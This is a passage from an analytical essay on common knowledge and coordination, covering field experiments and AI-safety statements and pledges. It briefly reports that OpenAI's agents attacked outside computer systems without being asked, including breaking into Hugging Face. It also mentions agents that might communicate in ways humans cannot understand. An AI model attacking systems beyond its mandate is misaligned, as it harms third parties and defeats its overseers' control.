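The main weakness is that Arias randomized the invitations but not who lived within reach of the loudspeaker. His finding that the CD had no effect comes from a randomized comparison, but the comparison between the CD and the cafeteria, which matters most for Chwe's argument, assumes that people on either side of a slope were alike. Arias found that the two areas had similar residents and housing, and his results held among homes within 300 meters of the town hall. But the groups were small, and he can't rule out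 some other difference between the neighborhoods.

The public broadcast may also have had more authority. It came from the town hall as the premiere of the first soap opera made in Quialana, while the CD came from a stranger who called it a pilot. And listeners may have learned what they were supposed to tell a surveyor without changing how they behaved at home. Arias reasonably replies that a change in what people feel able to say is itself a change in the norm, but that doesn't show whether any woman was safer.

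### Informing voters

Voters may want to coordinate even though their ballots are secret. In some countries, politicians give a community resources according to how it votes as a whole. Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019) argue in *When Does Information Influence Voters?* that a voter there may not want to support a better candidate unless she expects others to do so. If so, telling each voter privately how well a politician has performed would change little.

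Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Does the content and mode of delivery of information matter for electoral accountability?*, tested this in 678 precincts across 26 Mexican municipalities before the 2015 local elections. In 400 randomly chosen precincts, teams delivered leaflets about a federal audit of the local government. In one town, the leaflet reported that 28 percent of a fund for poor neighborhoods had gone to projects that didn't benefit them. In half of the 400 precincts, a team member also walked the streets with a loudspeaker on his back, which repeated a 30-second message that the neighbors were getting the leaflets too and that people should discuss them.

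The leaflets increased the vote for the mayor's party, even though they reported misspending. Most people had expected worse. The party gained 2.0 percentage points where the leaflets came without the loudspeaker and 0.7 points where they came with it. If publicity strengthens a message, the gain should have been larger with the loudspeaker, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the loudspeaker's added effect ran from −2.8 to +0.4 points, which is consistent with a drop but not with a large increase.

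This study is much larger than the one in Quialana, and its comparison of public and private delivery is fully randomized. But the loudspeaker created very little common knowledge. In a survey after the election, only about 9 percent of people in the precincts with a loudspeaker remembered one, compared with 3 percent in precincts that had received nothing. When people rated how many others in the community had received a leaflet, on a scale from 1 to 5, their answers were less than 0.1 higher with the loudspeaker than without it. People in the two groups were about equally likely to have discussed the leaflet.

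Mexican street vendors and political parties also use mobile loudspeakers, so residents may have ignored another one going past. The loudspeaker in Quialana was fixed in place, and its first entertainment program was a notable event, so the two loudspeakers were different treatments.

A 2017 experiment in India, which Arias and colleagues cite, is harder to explain this way. Researchers told voters about candidates' criminal records, and told some of them that many people nearby were getting the same information. Telling them this made no difference. The voters may not have believed it, or may have believed it but not expected anyone else to vote differently.

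Evidence from Benin is more favorable to the theory. *Breaking the Clientelistic Voting Equilibrium*, a working paper by Adida, Gottlieb and Kramon, describes an experiment in which voters received information about how well their legislators had performed. Voters rewarded good performance only when the information both came with a civics message about why performance mattered and spread widely within the electoral district. Otherwise, good news about an incumbent lowered the incumbent's share of the vote.

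EGAP's *Can Common Knowledge Improve Common Goods?* records that the researchers had also predicted that public information would affect voters more than private information. Their finding about wide distribution is not quite the same, because when information reaches most of a district, more voters know it and each may also expect others to know it. To measure the effect of that expectation, an experiment has to hold constant the number of voters who know the information.

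The same difficulty affects *Does raising voter expectations improve accountability?* (Gottlieb 2012), a study in Mali. Jessica Gottlieb selected 95 rural communes, which are groups of villages with a shared local government, and arranged civics courses in 370 villages across 64 of them. The courses covered what a local government must provide and how much money it has. In a typical village of a thousand people, about 30 attended. She then surveyed 5,560 people, who took part in imaginary elections.

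In the communes with courses, a hypothetical candidate with a poor record had to pay more to buy votes, and voters were better at settling on the same candidate. The courses worked better where they reached a majority of voters, as Gottlieb expected if people vote according to what they think others will do. But she offered the courses in about six villages per commune, regardless of the commune's size, so the communes where they reached a majority tended to have few villages and may differ in other ways. Nobody got the same lessons in private, so the study's results don't show how much of the effect came from what people learned about government and how much from what they learned about one another.

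The courses also had effects that Gottlieb didn't want. Politicians in the communes with courses seemed to become less open and held fewer public meetings. In *Why women participate less in civic activity*, Gottlieb (2014) found that civic activity rose among men but fell among women. Many Malians of both sexes regard politics as men's business, and she argues that the courses made it harder for women to take part by drawing attention to civic activity. Publicity can help people enforce an existing norm as well as abandon one.

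### Behavior that neighbors can see

If common knowledge works by changing what people expect of their neighbors, it should matter most for behavior that neighbors can see and punish. Two studies of radio in West Africa provide some evidence on this.

During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, health officials in Guinea asked families to stop nursing sick relatives at home and washing the bodies of the dead, because both practices spread the virus. But giving them up went against custom, and rumors made many people afraid of the treatment centers. Planners in the capital designed a national campaign to change this, and local hosts presented it on community radio stations in local languages.

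González-Torres (2023), in *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms*, compared places in Guinea that had a radio station in their own prefecture, a large administrative district, with places that could only pick up a neighboring prefecture's station. Kindia and Forécariah, for example, had similar access to community radio, and neither had Ebola before October 2014. Kindia, which had its own station, later had far fewer cases. Across the country, when the share of an area covered by its own prefecture's station was 10 percentage points higher, monthly infections were 13 to 18 percent lower. González-Torres estimates that Guinea would have had 470 to 500 fewer infections, or 13 percent of its total, if places that depended on a neighbor's station had had their own.

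She explains that a listener in Forécariah might hear that safe burials had become normal in Kindia but would still have to face their own neighbors at a funeral. When a local station broadcasts advice on safe burials, the listener knows that those neighbors have heard it too. Sharing a language with the station made no clear difference, which fits this explanation because neighbors can object to a burial whatever language they speak.

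A survey at the end of the epidemic adds some support. People who had heard about Ebola through the media, mostly radio, were more likely than people who had heard in other ways to think that their neighbors would seek treatment. The difference was larger where more neighbors had heard about it through the media. For washing hands and clothes with chlorine, which nobody was likely to punish, the media had little or no advantage over door-to-door visits and other sources.

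González-Torres didn't randomly assign the stations' locations, although infections followed similar trends in the two kinds of places before the campaign. She calls the evidence about neighbors only suggestive. The advantage of a local station may also come from its content, since people may trust it more or find its advice more relevant. In her model, local stations give more precise information about local conditions.

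The timing is another difficulty. Infections fell seven months after the official launch, or about four months after most stations had started the full campaign. González-Torres takes the delay as a sign of coordination, because people need time to realize that others have heard the same message. But in Chwe's account, the main advantage of a broadcast is that people know almost immediately that others have heard it. The delay could equally mean that the campaign was persuading people one by one.

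*Mass Media and Contraception Use* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2026) reports an experiment in Burkina Faso that shows what persuasion alone can do. The researchers randomly picked half of 16 local radio stations to run a family planning campaign for two and a half years. These stations broadcast ten short spots a day and three one-hour phone-in shows a week. The researchers also gave radios to randomly chosen women in households that had none, and surveyed about 7,500 women in all.

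In the campaign areas, women who received a radio were 5.3 percentage points more likely to use modern contraception than women who didn't. A separate comparison of all the women in campaign and non-campaign areas found almost the same difference, 5.1 points. Local clinics also recorded handing out more contraceptives, so the women weren't just telling surveyors what they wanted to hear.

The campaign was as public as the one in Guinea, but it seems to have worked by correcting what each woman believed. The share who thought modern contraception causes sterility fell from 26 to 17 percent. Women didn't want fewer children than before, and their views on gender roles and their embarrassment about buying contraceptives hardly changed. The campaign most helped women who had already used contraception, but it also helped those who wanted to avoid pregnancy and weren't using any. These women can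 act on better information without knowing who else has heard it.

Ordinary radio had the opposite effect. In the areas without the campaign, women who received a radio became 4.6 percentage points less likely to use contraception, although they knew as much about it as before and wanted as many children. Glennerster and colleagues suspect that debates and call-in shows caused the drop. These shows took up 17 percent of the most popular listening hours, and station managers said that callers often condemned family planning. About two-thirds of local women didn't use contraception, and listening may have made the rest feel pressure to conform. The drop was largest, at 8.7 points, among women who wanted no more children but weren't using contraception at the start.

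The researchers' explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, the use of contraception depends partly on what neighbors think, and some of the campaign's success may have come from replacing the call-in shows. The researchers think the new information is a more likely cause, because ordinary programs hadn't changed what women knew. But when a caller denounces contraception on the air, each listener knows that her neighbors have heard it too, so the calls may have worked like public events even though nobody planned them that way.

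### Villages and national politics

Publicity seems to help when people care what others will do and can easily tell that others have heard. The experiments don't show that public messages are more powerful than private ones in general. The market game met both conditions by design, and Quialana probably came close. In the Mexican precincts, few people noticed the publicity. In Burkina Faso, the women who responded to the campaign mostly needed facts.

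The results on norms are harder to reconcile. One evening's broadcast in Quialana changed what people thought their neighbors believed, but two and a half years of broadcasts in Burkina Faso did not change gender attitudes. The soap opera in Quialana made explicit claims about what the town believed, while the Burkina Faso campaign concentrated on medical information, which may account for some of the difference. Arias also surveyed people within days, and the effects he found might have faded if he had surveyed them as late as the Burkina Faso study did.

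Both kinds of experiment leave out much of what happens in national politics. The baker has two options and knows exactly what each will pay. No one opposes her, whereas a politician can respond to a message that threatens him. Municipal governments in Mexico tried to stop the leaflets, and the team had to replace two municipalities in the study because it received threats as soon as it arrived. A citizen deciding whether to join a national movement has to guess both how many allies she has and how her opponents will react.

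The size of the audience also matters. Someone in Quialana can picture most of the people within earshot, will meet them again, and can quickly find out whether they have changed their minds. A television viewer in a large country knows only a tiny part of the audience, and the people she knows may not be typical of it.

Arias and colleagues note that information about politicians often has larger effects when the mass media deliver it than when researchers deliver it privately. They also cite studies suggesting that radio helped coordinate support for the Nazis in Germany and violence during the Rwandan genocide. But a broadcast may also reach more people, repeat its message more often and carry more authority than a leaflet, so these comparisons can't show how much of the effect comes from common knowledge.

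A village may be a better model for a small national elite than for a national electorate. Legislators, or the heads of the leading companies in an industry, know one another by name and can see who attended a meeting, so they could tell more easily than television viewers who had heard a message. They also have more to lose than a baker who risks being left with unsold buns, and none of these experiments tested people like them.

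## Shared interpretation and the step to action

In the market game with the butcher and the baker, both players knew what a high price meant and what to make in response. People who witness a public event often know neither what it means nor how to respond. They may all have seen it, and know that the others saw it, but still disagree about what it showed or not know what to do next.

### Seeing the same thing differently

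For most of his book, Chwe treats a ceremony's content and its publicity separately, but he accepts that the two interact. He writes that common knowledge also depends on "a shared symbolic system" that lets each person know how the others understand a message.

One of his cases is "Daisy," a television commercial for President Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign. A small girl counts the petals she pulls off a flower, a man's voice takes over with a countdown, and a nuclear explosion fills the screen. The campaign paid to show it only once, but news programs repeated it. The commercial never named Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, who had talked openly about letting military commanders use small nuclear weapons. A viewer who connected it to him at once could assume that other viewers had too. An audience that had never heard of Goldwater would have seen a puzzling film about a child and a bomb.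 Johnson was already far ahead, so the election result doesn't show how much the commercial achieved.

When Nelson Mandela wore the green jersey of the South African team, the Springboks, at the 1995 rugby World Cup final in Johannesburg, he used a symbol that his whole country understood. Many black South Africans had long hated the jersey as a symbol of apartheid, and many white South Africans loved it. Everyone in the stadium knew this and knew that the others did, so the gesture needed no explanation. A white spectator could see what Mandela meant and hear thousands of other white people cheering him for it.

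Nigerians had no such shared interpretation of Sharia, or Islamic law, in 1977 and 1978, when an assembly debating a new constitution considered a federal Sharia court of appeal. Many Muslim members thought the court would complete a system that already existed in the northern states. Many Christian members saw it as a step toward an Islamic state. Both groups heard the same speeches in the same hall, so the proposal and the disagreement over it were common knowledge. A group of Muslim members walked out together. The public debate helped each side learn whom it could count on, but it did not bring the sides closer.

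### Agreeing to disagree

Such open disagreement seems to conflict with Aumann's *agreement theorem*, which he proved in the same 1976 paper as his definition of common knowledge. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities, reason correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimate of how likely something is. The theorem states that their estimates must then be equal, even if each has seen evidence that the other hasn't.

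Suppose two AI researchers, Priya and Tom, start with the same probabilities. It can't then be common knowledge that Priya thinks it 80 percent likely that AI companies are losing control of their models, while Tom thinks it 17 percent likely. If it were, Priya's estimate would be 80 percent in every state that the steps in Aumann's test can reach. Those states divide into groups, and Priya can't tell apart the states within a group. Her estimate is 80 percent within each group, so it is also 80 percent across all the groups together. Tom divides the same states into different groups, but by the same reasoning his estimate across all of them is 17 percent. Because the two started with the same probabilities, their estimates across the same set of states would have to be equal.

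Two people can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still reach different estimates if they started with different ones. Suppose Priya and Tom both hear of an accident that they consider four times as likely if AI companies are losing control as if they aren't. Priya began at 50 percent that the companies are losing control, so she moves to 80. Tom began at 5 percent, so he moves only to about 17. Each knows the other's estimate and how the other reached it, and neither has made a mistake.

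The theorem also applies only if people believe each other. If Tom suspects Priya of exaggerating to get attention, he doesn't know her real estimate. Monderer and Samet showed that when estimates are common p-belief rather than common knowledge, they can differ somewhat, but the largest possible difference shrinks as p approaches 1.

Joint action doesn't require equal estimates, though. If Priya and Tom would each support a slowdown at any risk above 10 percent, their estimates of 80 and 17 percent lead to the same decision. If Tom's threshold were 20 percent, a second accident that was equally strong evidence would raise his estimate to about 46 percent, and he would support a slowdown even though he and Priya still disagreed about the risk. But this works only if they agree on whether an accident is evidence of more risk or less. If Tom thinks that an accident caught during testing shows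 the tests are working, each new one will move their estimates further apart.

### One essay and its readers

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI systems were speeding up the development of their own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had recently attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He specified that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

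Three of Anthropic's main rivals responded the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right," Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anyone in the industry could see all four positions and tell that everyone else could see them too.

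People still didn't agree on what they had seen. In Gardels (2026), *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, the editor of the magazine Noema described Amodei as acknowledging that humans were losing control of the latest models, though Amodei had warned only that progress *could* outrun control. Gardels also called the proposal a "pause," a word Amodei had carefully avoided. As the essay's title suggests, a company that admits danger to reassure people may frighten them instead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture," meaning rules that favor the leading companies.

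Trump rejected the premise, posting on September 14 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy," according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). He also compared the fears to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He had already objected that pacing would give China an advantage, as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. Grech noted that by September 17, neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position they had publicly endorsed.

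A contradiction from someone with this much authority can discourage people from acting without changing their minds. The two employees who were thinking of complaining about their manager each needed to be at least 60 percent sure that the other would complain too. Suppose they have a video of his outburst, and each thinks the other is 90 percent likely to have seen it. If anyone who sees the video will complain, that is enough for both of them to go ahead. Then the manager announces that the video is an AI fabrication. One employee was in the room and knows it is real, but she thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that her colleague would believe it after seeing it. She now puts the chance that her colleague will complain at 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent, which is less than she needs, so she keeps quiet.

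The manager's denial works because convincing fabrications exist, even though nobody fabricated anything in this case. Fabricated video can also persuade people that everyone has witnessed an event that never happened. Viewers who have only a recording have to consider how others will judge it. People who were present together, or who have several independent recordings, have less reason to worry about that.

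Trump's posts could have had the same effect on a Republican legislator who was worried about AI. Even if she did not believe the risk was a "hoax", she could conclude that fewer of her colleagues would now speak up, because her own voters had also seen the posts and her colleagues knew that. She could conclude this whether or not Trump was right about the risk. The coverage cited no survey of what legislators thought their colleagues believed, so any estimate of the size of the effect is a guess.

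Trump's position then shifted. On September 29 he hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted a safety agreement he called "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start," while Sacks treated the work as finished. Reuters reported in early November that Trump did not mind guardrails if they didn't leave the country far behind China, and Bloomberg reported on November 19 that he opposed "any form of robust regulation."

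An official who followed all this would know that the president now accepted that AI needed some management, but she would be much less sure what he would let her do about it, or what other officials thought he would let them do.

### Two tables for slowing down

Even a shared reading of the danger leads to joint action only if the people concerned are waiting for one another. Imagine two AI companies, Alpha and Beta, that each choose between slowing down and racing ahead. The payoffs below are invented, and Alpha's comes first. In this version the companies face a coordination problem:

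| | Beta slows | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha slows** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Alpha races** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Beta slows, Alpha does better by slowing too, since it values a safer industry more than the lead it would gain by racing. If Beta races, Alpha does better by racing. The situation is therefore stable if both slow or if both race. If *q* is the probability that Beta will slow, slowing is worth 6*q* to Alpha on average and racing is worth 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + *q*. Alpha should slow if *q* is at least 0.6. A public event that raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.9 would change Alpha's decision from racing to slowing.

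Changing one number, the reward for racing while the other company slows, turns this into a free-rider problem:

| | Beta slows | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha slows** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **Alpha races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Racing is now worth 8*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 5*q*, which is more than the 6*q* from slowing for every possible *q*. Raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.9 shrinks the advantage of racing from 2.7 to 2.1. If Alpha were certain that Beta would slow, it would still gain 2 by racing. Both companies would rather both slow down than both race, and each may know this and know that the other knows it, but they race anyway.

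The companies can escape this only by changing the payoffs. If a company that raced while the other kept its promise faced a penalty of 4, its reward would fall from 8 to 4, and the companies would again have a coordination problem. They would then also need publicity, because both racing would still be a stable outcome.

If Alpha had three rivals, each independently 80 percent likely to slow, the chance that all three would slow would be only about half. A plan that needed every company to slow would then fall short of Alpha's 60 percent threshold.

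### What the companies' promises reveal

Leaders and employees of AI companies often say they can't slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under pressure "not to unilaterally slow." Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Anthropic had similarly said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

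These statements don't settle which table applies, because a company that expects its rivals to race will race under either one. The tables differ in what a company would do if it were sure its rivals were slowing down. A promise to slow down if the others do is reassuring in the coordination problem, because the company would have good reason to keep it, but in the free-rider problem a company could make the same promise and then break it.

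The three steps of Amodei's plan required different degrees of cooperation. For the first, he immediately committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, whatever its rivals did. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The second step, limiting the pace of progress, would require companies in democratic countries to act together, and the third would require agreement with authoritarian governments.

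The commitment to evaluators drew a matching promise within hours, while the call to slow down drew general agreement. One reason may be that a company knows what admitting an evaluator requires, whereas nobody had said how slow was slow enough, as Berkowitz pointed out. The four leaders were a little like Schelling's separated couple agreeing to meet without a place in mind. But admitting evaluators also costs a company much less than delaying a profitable model, so the difference isn't clear evidence that having a precise action matters.

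Evaluators could also make companies' later promises easier to trust. Dancers can see at once when one of them stops paying attention, because the pattern breaks, but AI companies can't see how fast a rival is training its next model. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. If the companies face a coordination problem, a trusted report that all of them are keeping to the agreed pace may be all they need. If they face a free-rider problem, the report helps only if someone penalizes a company that breaks its promise.

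There are some signs that coordination is at least part of the problem. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that pacing would be strategically useful to the leading companies even if their concern about safety is sincere. If so, each company would gain more if all of them slowed down. Amodei also thinks a coordinated approach would let companies do safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

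Other signs point to free riding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. A company that needed only reassurance about its rivals would have less need for a law. He also describes an older method that changes incentives directly. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In terms of the tables, this makes racing less attractive to a company, whatever it expects the others to do.

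Companies that want a law may still be fully willing to coordinate, though. They may need the government's help because American companies could break antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to slow down. Constantin reports that Amodei wanted a waiver.

### Researchers, officials and governments

The coordination table probably fits researchers better than it fits their employers. A researcher who is alone in calling for a slowdown may look disloyal or alarmist, but each colleague who joins her lowers that risk. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said that he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination mechanisms. There is also some free riding, because once a thousand people have signed, one more name adds little, and a worried researcher can leave the signing to others.

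Berkowitz reports that members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session in September to deal with AI, 51 days before an election. Legislators can face a coordination problem, a free-rider problem, or both. A member who would vote for a bill if it had a chance of passing faces the first, while one who wants the bill to pass but hopes others will anger its opponents by voting for it is free riding. Officials who work for the president have another reason for caution, because he can dismiss them no matter how many colleagues agree with them.

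Whether common knowledge leads governments to act together depends on what each fears most. If American and Chinese leaders both feared losing control of AI more than coming second, each would slow down if it were sure the other would too. If either would use the other's restraint to get ahead, they face a free-rider problem that a joint declaration will not solve. Neither government can easily tell which of these situations it is in.

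This uncertainty also limits what companies can do. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. If American companies were six months ahead, they could together slow down by at most six months before a Chinese company that wasn't slowing down caught up. Their main problem within that limit might be trusting one another, but even perfect trust among them would not be enough for a longer slowdown.

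### Acting without an alarm

Grace doubts that people are waiting for a common signal. Yudkowsky had compared such a signal to a fire alarm, and she points out that people often ignore real ones. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing alarm, the person sitting among actors still stayed put. She also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some may have been unwilling to leave before paying or finishing their meals, although she isn't sure how well the evidence supports this.

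These failures matter for the theory because people know about them. Someone who has seen others ignore an alarm can't be sure that everyone will think it sensible to leave when the next one rings. An alarm may help in a simpler way that doesn't require common knowledge. Grace suggests that it may give nervous people an objective reason to cite if anyone calls them foolish.

In Grace's own account, the presence of other people makes each person slower to act on a danger but doesn't stop everyone from acting. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for the next person to speak. She compares this to people coming to accept that the world is round, which doesn't require a single moment when everyone learns that everyone else has accepted it.

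The events of 2026 partly support her view. Employees signed their statement in July and Amodei published his essay in September, though no agreed threshold had prompted them. In an interview that Gardels quotes, the former head of Google Eric Schmidt had predicted that abilities would grow month by month, with no single day of realization. But the people who spoke up mostly asked for a way to act together, and gradual persuasion doesn't supply one, even if it can convince individual researchers of the danger. A company that is just as convinced can still race because of the coordination problem.

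One reply to Grace accepts that natural alarms are rare and concludes that people should therefore build some. It argues that mechanisms for creating common knowledge take resources to build, so they are unlikely to exist unless someone has deliberately built them, and that without them people tend to act too late. Its examples are COVID-19, Chernobyl, global warming and the space shuttle Challenger. A list of disasters is weak evidence because it leaves out the dangers that people dealt with in time. Challenger is a particularly poor example because engineers warned their managers directly the night before the launch, and the managers overruled them.

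The reply is stronger as an argument about design. Schmidt had also said in his interview that people should unplug AI agents that start communicating in ways humans don't understand. To turn his opinion into an alarm, the companies would have to adopt it together in advance, agree on a test for when agents had reached that point, and say which systems they would switch off. After an accident, each company could then know what the others thought it meant and what they were about to do, without having to debate it while the danger grew.

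### The four conditions

An event can help people act together to the extent that it meets four conditions. Even if it meets all four, people may not act, because they may still expect one another to do nothing.

1. **The event reaches the relevant group.** These are the people whose joint action is in question, such as voters, officials, researchers, AI companies or governments.
2. **Its members can tell that it did.** Each has good reason to think that the others witnessed the event and that they can think the same of her.
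3. **They read it alike.** They needn't agree on every probability, but each has to expect that the others will draw a similar enough conclusion to favor the same response.
4. **They face a coordination problem with a known action to take.** Each wants to act if enough others do, and knows what acting would involve.

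## Hearings and joint statements on AI

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. The statement calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a preamble, the center wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared those concerns. Chwe argues that public events serve this purpose, but their organizers seldom state it so plainly.

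A Senate hearing two weeks earlier had shown the difficulty. Senator Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a line Altman had written in 2015 calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Altman said he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world" only after another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that jobs were probably not Altman's worst fear.

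### One sentence and its names

The statement has 22 words, so a news bulletin can quote it in full, and everyone who hears about it hears the same thing. It also gives people little to object to. Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a much longer letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Readers of a long letter can't tell which parts a signatory cares about, and someone who dislikes one paragraph may not sign.

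The list of names mattered more than the wording. A researcher who had kept her worries to herself could see that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected people in her field, had put theirs in writing. She could also tell that her colleagues had seen their names at the top of the list. If she now raised the subject at work, nobody could easily treat her worries as a personal quirk.

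The first signatures on the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk appeared together, so no signatory had to stand alone in public. Callisto, a reporting system for survivors of assault, solves a similar problem by holding each report until there is a second one. The center also confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This matters because a widely publicized fake signature makes readers doubt the others. The organizers of the pause letter were less careful at first, and their list briefly included Xi Jinping.

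The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies (Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Executives from Microsoft, professors from Chinese universities, the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, also signed. So did John Schulman, who would later sign the employees' statement of July 2026 to help establish common knowledge.

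A public list also shows who is missing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and neither did any other leader at Meta, where he worked. Researchers there could tell that the company's leaders had not signed and that their colleagues had noticed.

The sentence gave politicians something to quote. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used it in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. She didn't have to defend the idea of extinction as her own, because she could cite people who knew more about AI than her critics did. Other events also made the subject easier to raise that year. When the statement was published, ChatGPT was six months old, and Hinton had left Google four weeks earlier to speak freely about the risks. The center's press release mentions a poll in which 61 percent of Americans already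 thought AI threatened humanity's future. Persuading the public may therefore have mattered less than showing experts that they wouldn't be speaking out alone.

### What the signatures left open

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence didn't explain how to reduce the risk or who should do it. This probably helped the organizers collect names, because people could sign it whether they thought the companies should stop or thought the safest outcome was for their own company to build advanced AI first.

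So the statement made it widely known that these people were worried, but not what any of them would do about it. This matters for Alpha and Beta, the two invented AI companies that should each slow down only if the other is at least 60 percent likely to do so. Suppose the statement leaves Alpha 95 percent sure that Beta's chief executive is worried. If Alpha thinks a worried rival has a one in five chance of slowing down, and an unworried one has none, the chance that Beta slows is 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 percent. That is well below 60 percent, so Alpha keeps racing. Even if more signatures made Alpha certain that Beta's chief executive was worried, the chance would rise only to 20 percent. To change Alpha's decision, Beta would have to show what it does when it is worried.

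All three chief executives went on building more powerful systems, and more than three years passed before they called for pacing.

### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think the companies had a simpler motive for warning that their products could end humanity, which was to show investors how powerful those products were. The linguist Emily Bender made this argument in 2023, adding that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. DW recalled that Altman, who often asked for regulation, had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over planned EU rules, then partly withdrew the threat. LeCun later called it "intellectually dishonest" of Amodei to warn of the dangers while building the same kind of system, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

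The criticism is much stronger against the executives than against the professors. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a given person is worried. A chief executive might have a 90 percent chance of signing if he is worried, and a 60 percent chance if he isn't but likes the publicity. His signature raises the reader's estimate only to 60 percent. A professor with nothing to sell might have a 50 percent chance of signing if she is worried and a 5 percent chance if she isn't. Her signature raises the estimate to about 91 percent. These figures are invented, but readers do learn more from a signature when the signer has less to gain from it.

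Like Trump's talk of a hoax, the suspicion can discourage even a legislator who doesn't share it, if she expects her colleagues to dismiss the warning as a sales pitch.

### A call for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) is more definite than the 2023 statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its preamble, like the one in 2023, aims to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

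Hinton and Bengio signed again, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. Everyone in the industry could accept the earlier statement, but following the new one would have stopped the companies' main project.

The new list reached further outside the field. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. It also includes evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, five Nobel laureates and Prince Harry. A Republican who worries about AI might learn little from seeing Rice's name, but from Bannon's she learns that she can hold this view without abandoning her party, and that other Republicans can see this too. Democrats learn the same from Rice's name.

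AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. The Future of Life Institute soon reported more than 15,000, along with coverage from the Associated Press, Fox, CBS and The Guardian, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000. Though large for an open letter, that total is weak evidence of what one's neighbors think, since even if every signatory were American, they would make up about one American in 7,000.

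Voters could learn more about one another from a poll that the institute released on the same day. In it, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from this last figure that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence." The poll doesn't show this, because the 95 percent also includes people who are unsure, or who want light regulation and fast progress. Even the 64 percent figure could correct pluralistic ignorance only among people who heard about the poll and believed it.

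The 2025 statement comes closer than the 2023 one to naming an action, but its signatories could only request that action, because only governments can prohibit a technology. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, as Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and this probably did more to prompt the bill than the statement, which was eleven months old.

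### A hot day in 1988

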